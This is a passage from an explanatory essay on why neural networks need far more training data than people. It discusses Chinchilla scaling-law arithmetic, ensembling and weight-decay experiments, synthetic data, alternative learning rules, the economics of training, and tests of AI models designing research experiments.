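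Changing the weights for every user may not be necessary. Patel complained that a model helping him with an essay learned his style after a few paragraphs and lost it when the session ended. The blogger thezvi replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel could put examples of his style in the prompt each time. Amodei told Patel that a million tokens of context can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read, and that this might be enough for most work.

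Patel doubts that notes can replace practice. He compares the idea to a series of saxophone students who each try the instrument once, write down what went wrong and pass the notes to the next beginner.

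## Would larger networks or better training methods close the gap?

Networks may need so much data because they are too small. Larger models generally reach a given level of performance with less data, and a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their strongest closed models, but estimates run from about 1 trillion to 10 trillion weights. If one synapse is roughly equivalent to one weight, the brain is 10 to 100 times larger than these models. Patel, who estimates that the leading models have about 5 trillion weights, describes this argument and rejects it.

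### Is a synapse worth one weight?

Nobody knows how many weights in an artificial network are equivalent to one synapse. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, and needed five to eight layers to do it well. A brain could therefore be equivalent to a far larger artificial network than its synapse count suggests. But much of the detail they reproduced may have no effect on what the brain computes, and they didn't test how many real neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network.

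Other considerations make the brain's effective size look smaller. A language model applies the same weights to every token. An image network can use one edge detector across a whole picture, while the visual cortex needs separate copies for different parts of the scene. Many synapses also serve movement and balance, which a chatbot doesn't need. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2024) adds in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that people can lose a large part of the brain early in life and still develop surprisingly well.

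The estimate of 10 to 100 times could therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction. Patel's objection does not depend on this estimate, because it applies even to an infinitely large network.

### What an infinitely large model would save

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to the results, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they designed with its help:

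L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can be certain how a text will continue. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

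Training takes about 6ND calculations, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% less data. At the best split between size and data, a small shift either way makes no difference to the loss. That requires

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. If the model becomes infinitely large, the size term disappears, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total loss. Let D′ be the smaller amount of data that the infinite model needs:

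B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

So an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with 8.5 times less data, whatever the original budget. Patel rounds this to about ten.

The published constants contain errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected exponents are α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which reduce the saving to a factor of 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same formula to results from a different collection of web text, with both exponents at 0.353, which also gives a factor of 7.1.

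| Starting point | Change in size | Data saved, published constants | Data saved, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split of size and data | 20 times as many weights | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| Best split of size and data | Infinitely many weights | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| 8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | Infinitely many weights | 55 times | 166 times |

According to Patel's figures, the brain is 20 times larger than a leading model, so the first row shows the saving we would expect if his version of the argument is right.

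The smallest Llama 3 model, in the last row, trained on almost 1,900 tokens per weight, whereas the corrected formula recommends about 20. Developers train small models on this much data because small models are cheaper to run. With so much data and so few weights, most of the model's reducible loss comes from its small size, so a larger model would save much more data.

Some of the gap in language data therefore comes from what companies choose to build. At Patel's rate, the small Llama 3 trained on about 54,000 times as many words as an 18-year-old has encountered. An infinitely large model would still need 90 to 270 billion tokens to match the small Llama 3, or roughly 300 to 1,000 times the person's words. Size could account for a good part of the ratio for a small, heavily trained model, but it makes little difference to a 100,000-fold gap for a model near the best split between size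 and training data.

### How far the formula can be trusted

An infinite model is well outside the range of the experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the original advice on dividing a computing budget between model size and data holds up well. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions get worse as the test models' computation increases beyond that of the models used to fit it.

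The formula is especially inaccurate when a model has many weights and little data. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five training runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, some of which had much higher losses than other models trained with similar amounts of computation. A brain with 10^14 synapses that receives 280 million tokens of language (Patel's 210 million words) has about three millionths of a token per synapse. Including sight and touch would raise this ratio, but nobody knows by how much.

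The calculation also assumes that model size and data contribute separately to the loss. If larger models learned more from each additional token, the saving could be greater. The formula describes one way of training, mostly with a single pass through the text, so a better method would have different constants.

The most serious difficulty is that the formula measures how well a model predicts web text, and people aren't good at that. With a brain's 10^14 weights and a person's 280 million tokens, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 3.52, or a perplexity of about 34. It predicts the same loss for a model smaller than the smallest version of GPT-2, with 77 million weights and two billion tokens. Such a poor result for a brain may be less absurd than it sounds, since Gwern notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, although it is far worse than they are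 at most other things.

By the formula's measure, then, people may do no better than it predicts for a network of their size. Patel concludes from the size calculation that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". To establish that, researchers would need to compare people and models on a task both can do, such as reasoning about a story, and measure how performance changes with the amount of data. The calculation does show that making current models larger won't let them reach their present losses with only as much text as a person gets.

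### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to get more from a text is to repeat it. Stern and colleagues report that in the 2023 work on limited data, up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best result they could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. That is about 150 million words, close to what a teenager who reads a lot has encountered. They started with the usual approach of repeating the data and making the network larger. Beyond a certain point, both made the network worse because it overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training text that didn't help with new text. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

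They then strengthened weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training. A weight then stays large only if the data repeatedly supports it, which makes it harder for the network to memorise chance patterns. The largest networks needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With this change, larger networks always did better, up to the largest tested, which had 1.4 billion weights. It did as well as the usual approach would have done with 2.09 times the data. An infinitely large network would raise that figure only to an estimated 2.29, so in this experiment too, increasing the size further would help little.

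The other main ingredient was ensembling. The researchers trained several networks on the same text, with different starting weights and a different order of documents, then averaged their predictions. Three networks of 300 million weights together did better than the estimated performance of a single infinitely large network. One explanation is that a text has many useful patterns, and each network tends to learn a different subset of them. The ensemble also did better when each network overfit slightly more than would be best for a network used alone.

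An ensemble of five networks, each with 1.4 billion weights, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. The headline factor of 5.17 is an estimate for infinitely many infinitely large networks, which nobody can train. A smaller version is practical. The researchers used an ensemble of eight networks to write new text, then trained one network of 300 million weights on that text and the original. This network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single network of the same size.

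Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The losses for all three approaches fell with almost the same exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24. If this continues, the better methods will reduce the text needed to reach a given loss by a roughly constant factor, however much data there is.

Training an existing model further on mathematics gave a larger reduction in data. An ensemble of eight models trained on four billion tokens scored higher on three mathematics tests than one model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold reduction. Part of it came from better settings and repeated passes over the data, which the model with more data didn't get. All the models also started from Llama 3.2, which had already had extensive training.

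### The Slowrun records

The company Q Labs runs a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), in which entrants train on a fixed sample of 100 million tokens of web text and the lowest loss on new text wins. One track has almost no limit on computation. In March 2026, Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

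The winning entry used strong weight decay and an ensemble, much as Kim and colleagues had. Entrants also trained each new network partly to imitate the previous one, so that later networks could build on what earlier ones had learned. The networks ran some of their middle layers several times, which gave them more computation per token without adding weights.

The record loss fell from 3.402 in late February to 3.045 on 19 March, when Q Labs announced the tenfold saving, and to 3.001 on 23 April. The April entry ran for 68 hours on 32 processors, about 350 times the computing time of the first baseline, which ran for 47 minutes on eight. A later method achieved about a 12.9-fold saving on the same task.

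These savings can't simply be multiplied by the factor of seven or eight for infinite size, because the winning entries already use networks that are very large for their data. The tenfold saving also can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' factor of 5.17, because the two groups used different baselines. But both groups found substantial gains using about as much text as a child or teenager encounters, so the methods in common use clearly don't extract everything they could from it.

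### Generating more text

Rewriting the training text, which helped with fine-tuning, can help in pretraining too. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and others had another model rewrite each document in their 200 million tokens up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia article. They then trained a network on the rewrites along with the originals. A well-tuned network trained only on originals would need 1.48 times as much original data to do as well.

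Placing a document's rewrites one after another, followed by the original, raised the saving to 1.64 times. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each piece led to the next raised it to 1.80 times. These gains added to those from ensembling, so a network seems to learn something from the new text that averaging several networks doesn't provide.

Llama 3.1 8B wrote the new text and had trained on trillions of tokens, so the method saves no data once that training is counted. Kim and colleagues doubt that their student network was merely copying a teacher trained on more data, because a student five times larger gained even more from the same rewrites. A direct test would use a model trained only on the original 200 million tokens to write the new text, but they found that models of this size couldn't follow the instructions.

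Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining generates new training text without relying on a better-informed writer. In 2025, Zitong Yang and others searched a collection of text for pairs of related documents and trained a model to write one document of each pair from the other. This requires the model to learn what the documents have in common, which ordinary training on separate documents doesn't directly teach. The researchers then used the model to write new documents and added them to the training data.

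The researchers trained networks of three and six billion weights on up to a trillion tokens. The method improved question answering by up to about 60% as much as 20 times more original text would have. They used an outside model to find the related documents, but not to write the new ones. Unlike the Slowrun results, this shows a benefit at a scale closer to that of commercial models.

Like practice in a world model, all these methods use more computation so that they need less data. That is worthwhile for a company that is running out of text, but it is weaker evidence that networks can learn as people do.

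### Is the brain's learning rule better?

Almost all the networks described here learn by backpropagation, in which the training program works backwards from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how to adjust each weight. Real neurons would have trouble doing exactly this, because the error signals would have to return through connections that match the forward ones in strength, and the brain would have to keep these signals separate from its ordinary activity. The brain therefore probably uses some other rule, which might learn more from each example.

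Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, has come to suspect that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us", as he said in a 2023 interview that Gwern quotes. His reason was that language models know far more than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.

This is a good argument that backpropagation stores a lot of knowledge in few connections, but learning a lot from few examples is a different ability. A brain has a vast number of synapses and only a few billion seconds of experience, so it benefits more from learning quickly than from storing knowledge compactly. A language model has far fewer connections and far more data, so compact storage matters more. Hinton could be right that backpropagation is better at packing knowledge into weights, and the brain could still need fewer examples.

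Gwern offers more direct evidence for Hinton's side. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that neurons could plausibly follow, and in Gwern's assessment these at best roughly match backpropagation. But researchers designed most of them to respect the limits of real neurons, then tested them on computers that don't have those limits. Backpropagation has also had decades of tuning. The results show that nobody has found the brain's rule or one clearly better than backpropagation, which is weak evidence about how good the brain's rule is.

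In 2024, Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and others described "prospective configuration", an alternative to backpropagation that they claim has an advantage when data is limited. In backpropagation, the weights change first, and the network's activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, given the correct answer, and the weights then change to make that activity more likely next time.

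Prospective configuration is meant to stop new learning from damaging old knowledge. In the paper's example, a bear expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river, but then its ear is injured and it hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led the bear to expect the sound. Because the expectation of smell depends on some of the same connections, the bear also becomes less sure that it will smell salmon. Prospective configuration strengthens other connections in the same step to keep the expectation of smell from weakening.

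In simulations, the rule beat backpropagation when networks learned from one example at a time, had few examples or faced a changing task. Animals learn under all these conditions. However, the networks were small, and letting the neurons settle before every change takes extra computation. Nobody has shown that the advantage holds in a large language model, or that it approaches a factor of 1,000. Language models also train on large batches of varied text, which already reduces the interference the rule is meant to prevent.

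The Chinchilla law suggests that a much better learning rule would have to raise the data exponent. With the published exponent of 0.28, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data. With an exponent of 0.5, it would take only four times as much, and the advantage would grow with every further halving. Hoffmann and colleagues treat 0.5 as a theoretical limit for this kind of training and encourage researchers to get closer to it. The recipes that Kim and colleagues tested improved the constant but left the exponent almost unchanged.

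### Very large networks trained differently

Gwern proposes that backpropagation is good enough and that researchers use it on the wrong kind of network. On this view, the brain is an enormously oversized network that learns in very large steps from a small, varied and carefully filtered set of experiences. The large steps prevent it from settling into a solution that fits only particular examples, and eventually "catapult" it to solutions that work much more generally. Until then, it performs badly and remembers few details.

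Such a network would learn from little data and be poor at reciting it, making it more like a person than a language model. The proposal would also explain why making an ordinary model larger helps so little, since the extra weights would be useful only with the right training.

Kim and colleagues' results offer some support for the idea that larger networks could close the gap. Their larger networks did worse with ordinary training but better with much stronger weight decay. As size increased under the stronger decay, performance approached a limit far faster than the Chinchilla law would predict, but it improved smoothly, with no sign of a sudden jump. Their largest network had seven weights for every token, whereas a brain has more than 350,000 synapses for every token of language a person meets, so a jump could still occur at a higher ratio than they tested.

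Gwern rates the idea as "unlikely" but suggests testing it by training a network with several trillion weights for relatively few steps, repeatedly raising the learning rate to high values. Researchers would then test the network on arithmetic and on images altered to fool ordinary networks, because doing well on these tests depends on having learned a general rule. Low loss on web text would be a poor measure of success because, under the proposal, the network should understand more than it memorises.

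## If the gap is real, does deep learning lack something fundamental?

If Gwern's proposal worked, networks would learn from far less data without a new learning rule, so a gap in data doesn't by itself show that deep learning lacks something fundamental. People also use "lacks something fundamental" to mean different things. They may mean that networks can't acquire some human abilities however much data they get, that people have a learning mechanism machines don't, or that networks can learn the same things but only with more data.

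### Ceiling, mechanism or price

A simple learning curve helps keep these claims apart:

error = c + a / D^b

D is the number of examples. The constant a sets the scale of the error, b sets how fast it falls as D grows, and c is the error that no amount of data removes. The Chinchilla law has this form when the network's size is fixed.

If a network's c is above the human error rate, more data alone can't bring it to human accuracy. If only a is higher than a person's, the network needs the same multiple of a person's examples at every level of skill. If b is lower than a person's, that multiple grows with the level of skill. Cutting the avoidable error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data when b is 0.5, but about 3,700 times as much when b is 0.28.

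A ratio such as 100,000 to one shows only that networks need more data than humans. It can be calculated properly only for a network that has reached the human level, so it can't be evidence that the network is limited to something lower. To demonstrate such a limit, researchers would have to show that errors stop falling while still above the human rate, even as the data and the network keep growing. Training on both word orders largely removes the reversal curse, which looks like a limit of this kind, so that limit comes from one way of preparing the data rather than from neural networks in general.

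Needing a lot of data can still be a hard limit on what a network can learn when that data doesn't exist. The few speakers of Kalamang will never produce a trillion tokens of it.

A learning curve can't show that a network lacks a mechanism, since the network could also need more data because it is too small or started with less knowledge. Byrnes's driving test could help separate these explanations, but until someone runs it, the best evidence comes from looking for particular mechanisms. The strongest candidate for a missing mechanism is lasting memory of a single experience, for which current models have only partial counterparts. This is a real deficiency, but it isn't clear that fixing it would require anything other than deep learning.

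### Those who think a mechanism is missing

Sutskever infers from people's skill at mathematics and programming "the existence of some machine learning principle" that current training doesn't use. He told Patel that he has opinions about what it is but can't discuss them freely, so nobody outside his company can assess the idea. He doesn't seem to think it lies outside deep learning. When Patel mentioned that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had found it hard to train a value function for long chains of reasoning, Sutskever replied that this was "nothing deep learning can't do".

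He does think scaling up current methods won't be enough. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also thinks researchers can test new ideas without the largest computers, since no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. He imagines a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

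Other critics disagree about what is missing. LeCun wants models to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. He builds those models from neural networks, so he is criticising language models, not deep learning as a whole. Marcus wants explicit symbolic models. Lake and his co-authors argued in 2016 that networks lacked several ingredients of human learning, including the ability to build new concepts from familiar parts. Lake's 2023 experiment with Baroni weakened that criticism, because an ordinary network acquired this ability with the right training.

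Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, is another critic of language models. Patel told Amodei that, in Sutton's view, a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom training environments to learn to use Excel, though he warned that Sutton might not put it that way. This spending is weaker evidence that models lack that core than it seems, because companies could be spending that much to get very reliable results, or because they can afford it.

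### Those who think it is mostly a matter of price

In 2023, Hinton told MIT Technology Review that people's advantage in learning speed disappears if you compare them with a pretrained language model that gets a few examples of a new task. Later results with grammar books and coloured grids mostly support his claim about learning from a prompt. They don't show that models can learn from so few examples by changing their weights.

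The LessWrong post argues that known methods, such as world models, replay, synthetic data and larger networks, could close most of the gap. Most of these methods save data by using more computation. The post concedes that the best results with world models come from small, closed environments, and that nobody has built a world model general enough to train a language model in. The savings measured so far from larger networks and better training are small compared with the ratios for language data. Whether known methods would close "most" of the gap depends on how much of the raw ratio reflects models' extra knowledge.

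Amodei called the difference in data "a genuine puzzle" but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, and that models began to generalise only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as companies add more kinds of task. In February 2026 he was 90% confident that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". His remaining doubts were mostly about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

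Amodei could be right about this even if Sutskever is right that a better principle exists, because a company can succeed with an inefficient method. Both men also have a financial interest in their answers, since Amodei's company sells models trained by current methods and Sutskever's raises money to find better ones.

### Cheap AI or distant AI?

Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, both think current algorithms lack something important. Byrnes expects that someone will find an algorithm that needs far less computation. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run an AI as capable and as fast as a person, and even train it from scratch. Bouchard instead concludes that human-level AI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap.

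The gap in data supports neither conclusion on its own. Byrnes's conclusion is about computation, which is separate from data, and he acknowledges that his estimate rests mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs. According to the LessWrong post, a training run for human-level AI is unlikely to come within a factor of 1,000 of what the best gaming card can do.

Bouchard's conclusion also depends on an assumption about how long it will take to find the missing idea. A commenter on the post pointed out that a working prototype could appear at any time and reach the leading models within a year. For example, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers became a central part of training at every leading company during 2025.

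### When inefficient training pays

A company can afford to train a model very inefficiently because every copy of the model shares the result. Suppose that teaching a model a skill costs C, that a person charges w for each task, and that running the model costs r per task. Training pays off after N tasks if

N × (w − r) > C

Patel mentions companies that hire specialists to show models how to turn old documents into polished Word files. Suppose, with invented prices, that teaching this skill costs $50 million, and that each file costs $20 when a person does it and $1 when the model does. The company then breaks even after about 2.6 million files. A model that learned from a hundredth of the data might cut the cost of teaching to $500,000, and the company would then break even after about 26,000 files. Better sample efficiency therefore matters much less for very common tasks than for rare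 ones.

Patel imagines someone who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. A human life is too short for that, and even a fully trained programmer can work on only one project at a time. The LessWrong post argues that models could stay 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely and still automate many jobs quickly.

But the company that pays for the training may not have long to earn its money back. Patel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that openly available models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He thinks competitors catch up so fast because they can train on a public model's answers.

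The calculation is unfavorable when N is small, when the task changes so often that the company has to keep paying C, or when the data is hard to get at any price. Robotics has the last problem, because there is no internet-scale record of physical movements to learn from. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* that the company microagi pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working.

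Patel says that even some office jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. In June 2026 he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028. Models can partly compensate by learning from the prompt, since they can read a company's documents without further training. Inefficient training therefore matters most when a task is rare or constantly changing and also involves more than a prompt can teach.

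### Bets on the gap

Several companies are trying to build models that learn from less data. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded in late 2025, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. It raised $180 million in January 2026 to look for new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent. By October it had raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, although it had no product (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*).

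The estimate is in line with the ratios for language data and has the same weakness, because it compares learners that end up knowing different things. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, has a smaller target. It aims to train models with 100 times less data. If Flapping Airplanes' estimate is right, a model that met this target would still be 1,000 to 10,000 times less efficient than a person.

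LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Sutskever's company, SSI, had raised $7 billion by August and might soon unveil a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

These investments aren't strong evidence that a new principle exists. A tenfold saving in data would be valuable wherever data is scarce, so investors could profit even if the human advantage is mostly a head start. Flapping Airplanes is also rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, which could make money without any advance in learning.

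### Could data-hungry AI find the remedy?

Patel says the leading AI companies plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. This could work even if those researchers needed an enormous amount of training, as long as they were good at choosing experiments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. The researchers compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

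The score compares how much processor time the model and the expert needed to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. This is a skill-only count, and the model had trained on vastly more text than any expert had read. But a model with an enormous lifetime count can evidently learn a lot from a few experiments.

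The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts'.

Finding a new learning principle might take originality that these problems don't require. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either, as 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned a standard method and 8% modified one. So the result doesn't show that models are less inventive than people, and 40 hours on one processor may be too little for anyone to invent much.

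Combining existing methods may be enough to reduce the amount of data neural networks need. The record entries in the Q Labs contest did this with weight decay and ensembles. If the LessWrong post is right that the remedies are mostly known, current models already have many of the skills needed to combine them. But if Sutskever is right that something is missing, TasteVal provides little evidence about whether AI could find it.

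The problems also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the problems, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had known the method. With only four problems, the drop wasn't statistically significant. But research on human-like learning has a similar difficulty, because the usual score, loss on web text, is a poor measure of what people are good at.

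Other tests also suggest that models are better at improving ideas than at having them. Prime Intellect had AI agents look for faster ways to train a small language model. The agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but struggled to come up with new ones, and they needed records set by people to keep improving. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

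That weakness may not matter much here, because people have already chosen the question. AI has solved famous math problems that people posed, and sample efficiency is also a well-known problem. But it is harder to state precisely, and no proof checker can confirm that a model learns as people do.

Forecasters disagree about how soon automated research could lead to such breakthroughs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two of them estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning that AI rapidly improves AI until it surpasses every human expert. Ege Erdil said around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo said above 50%.
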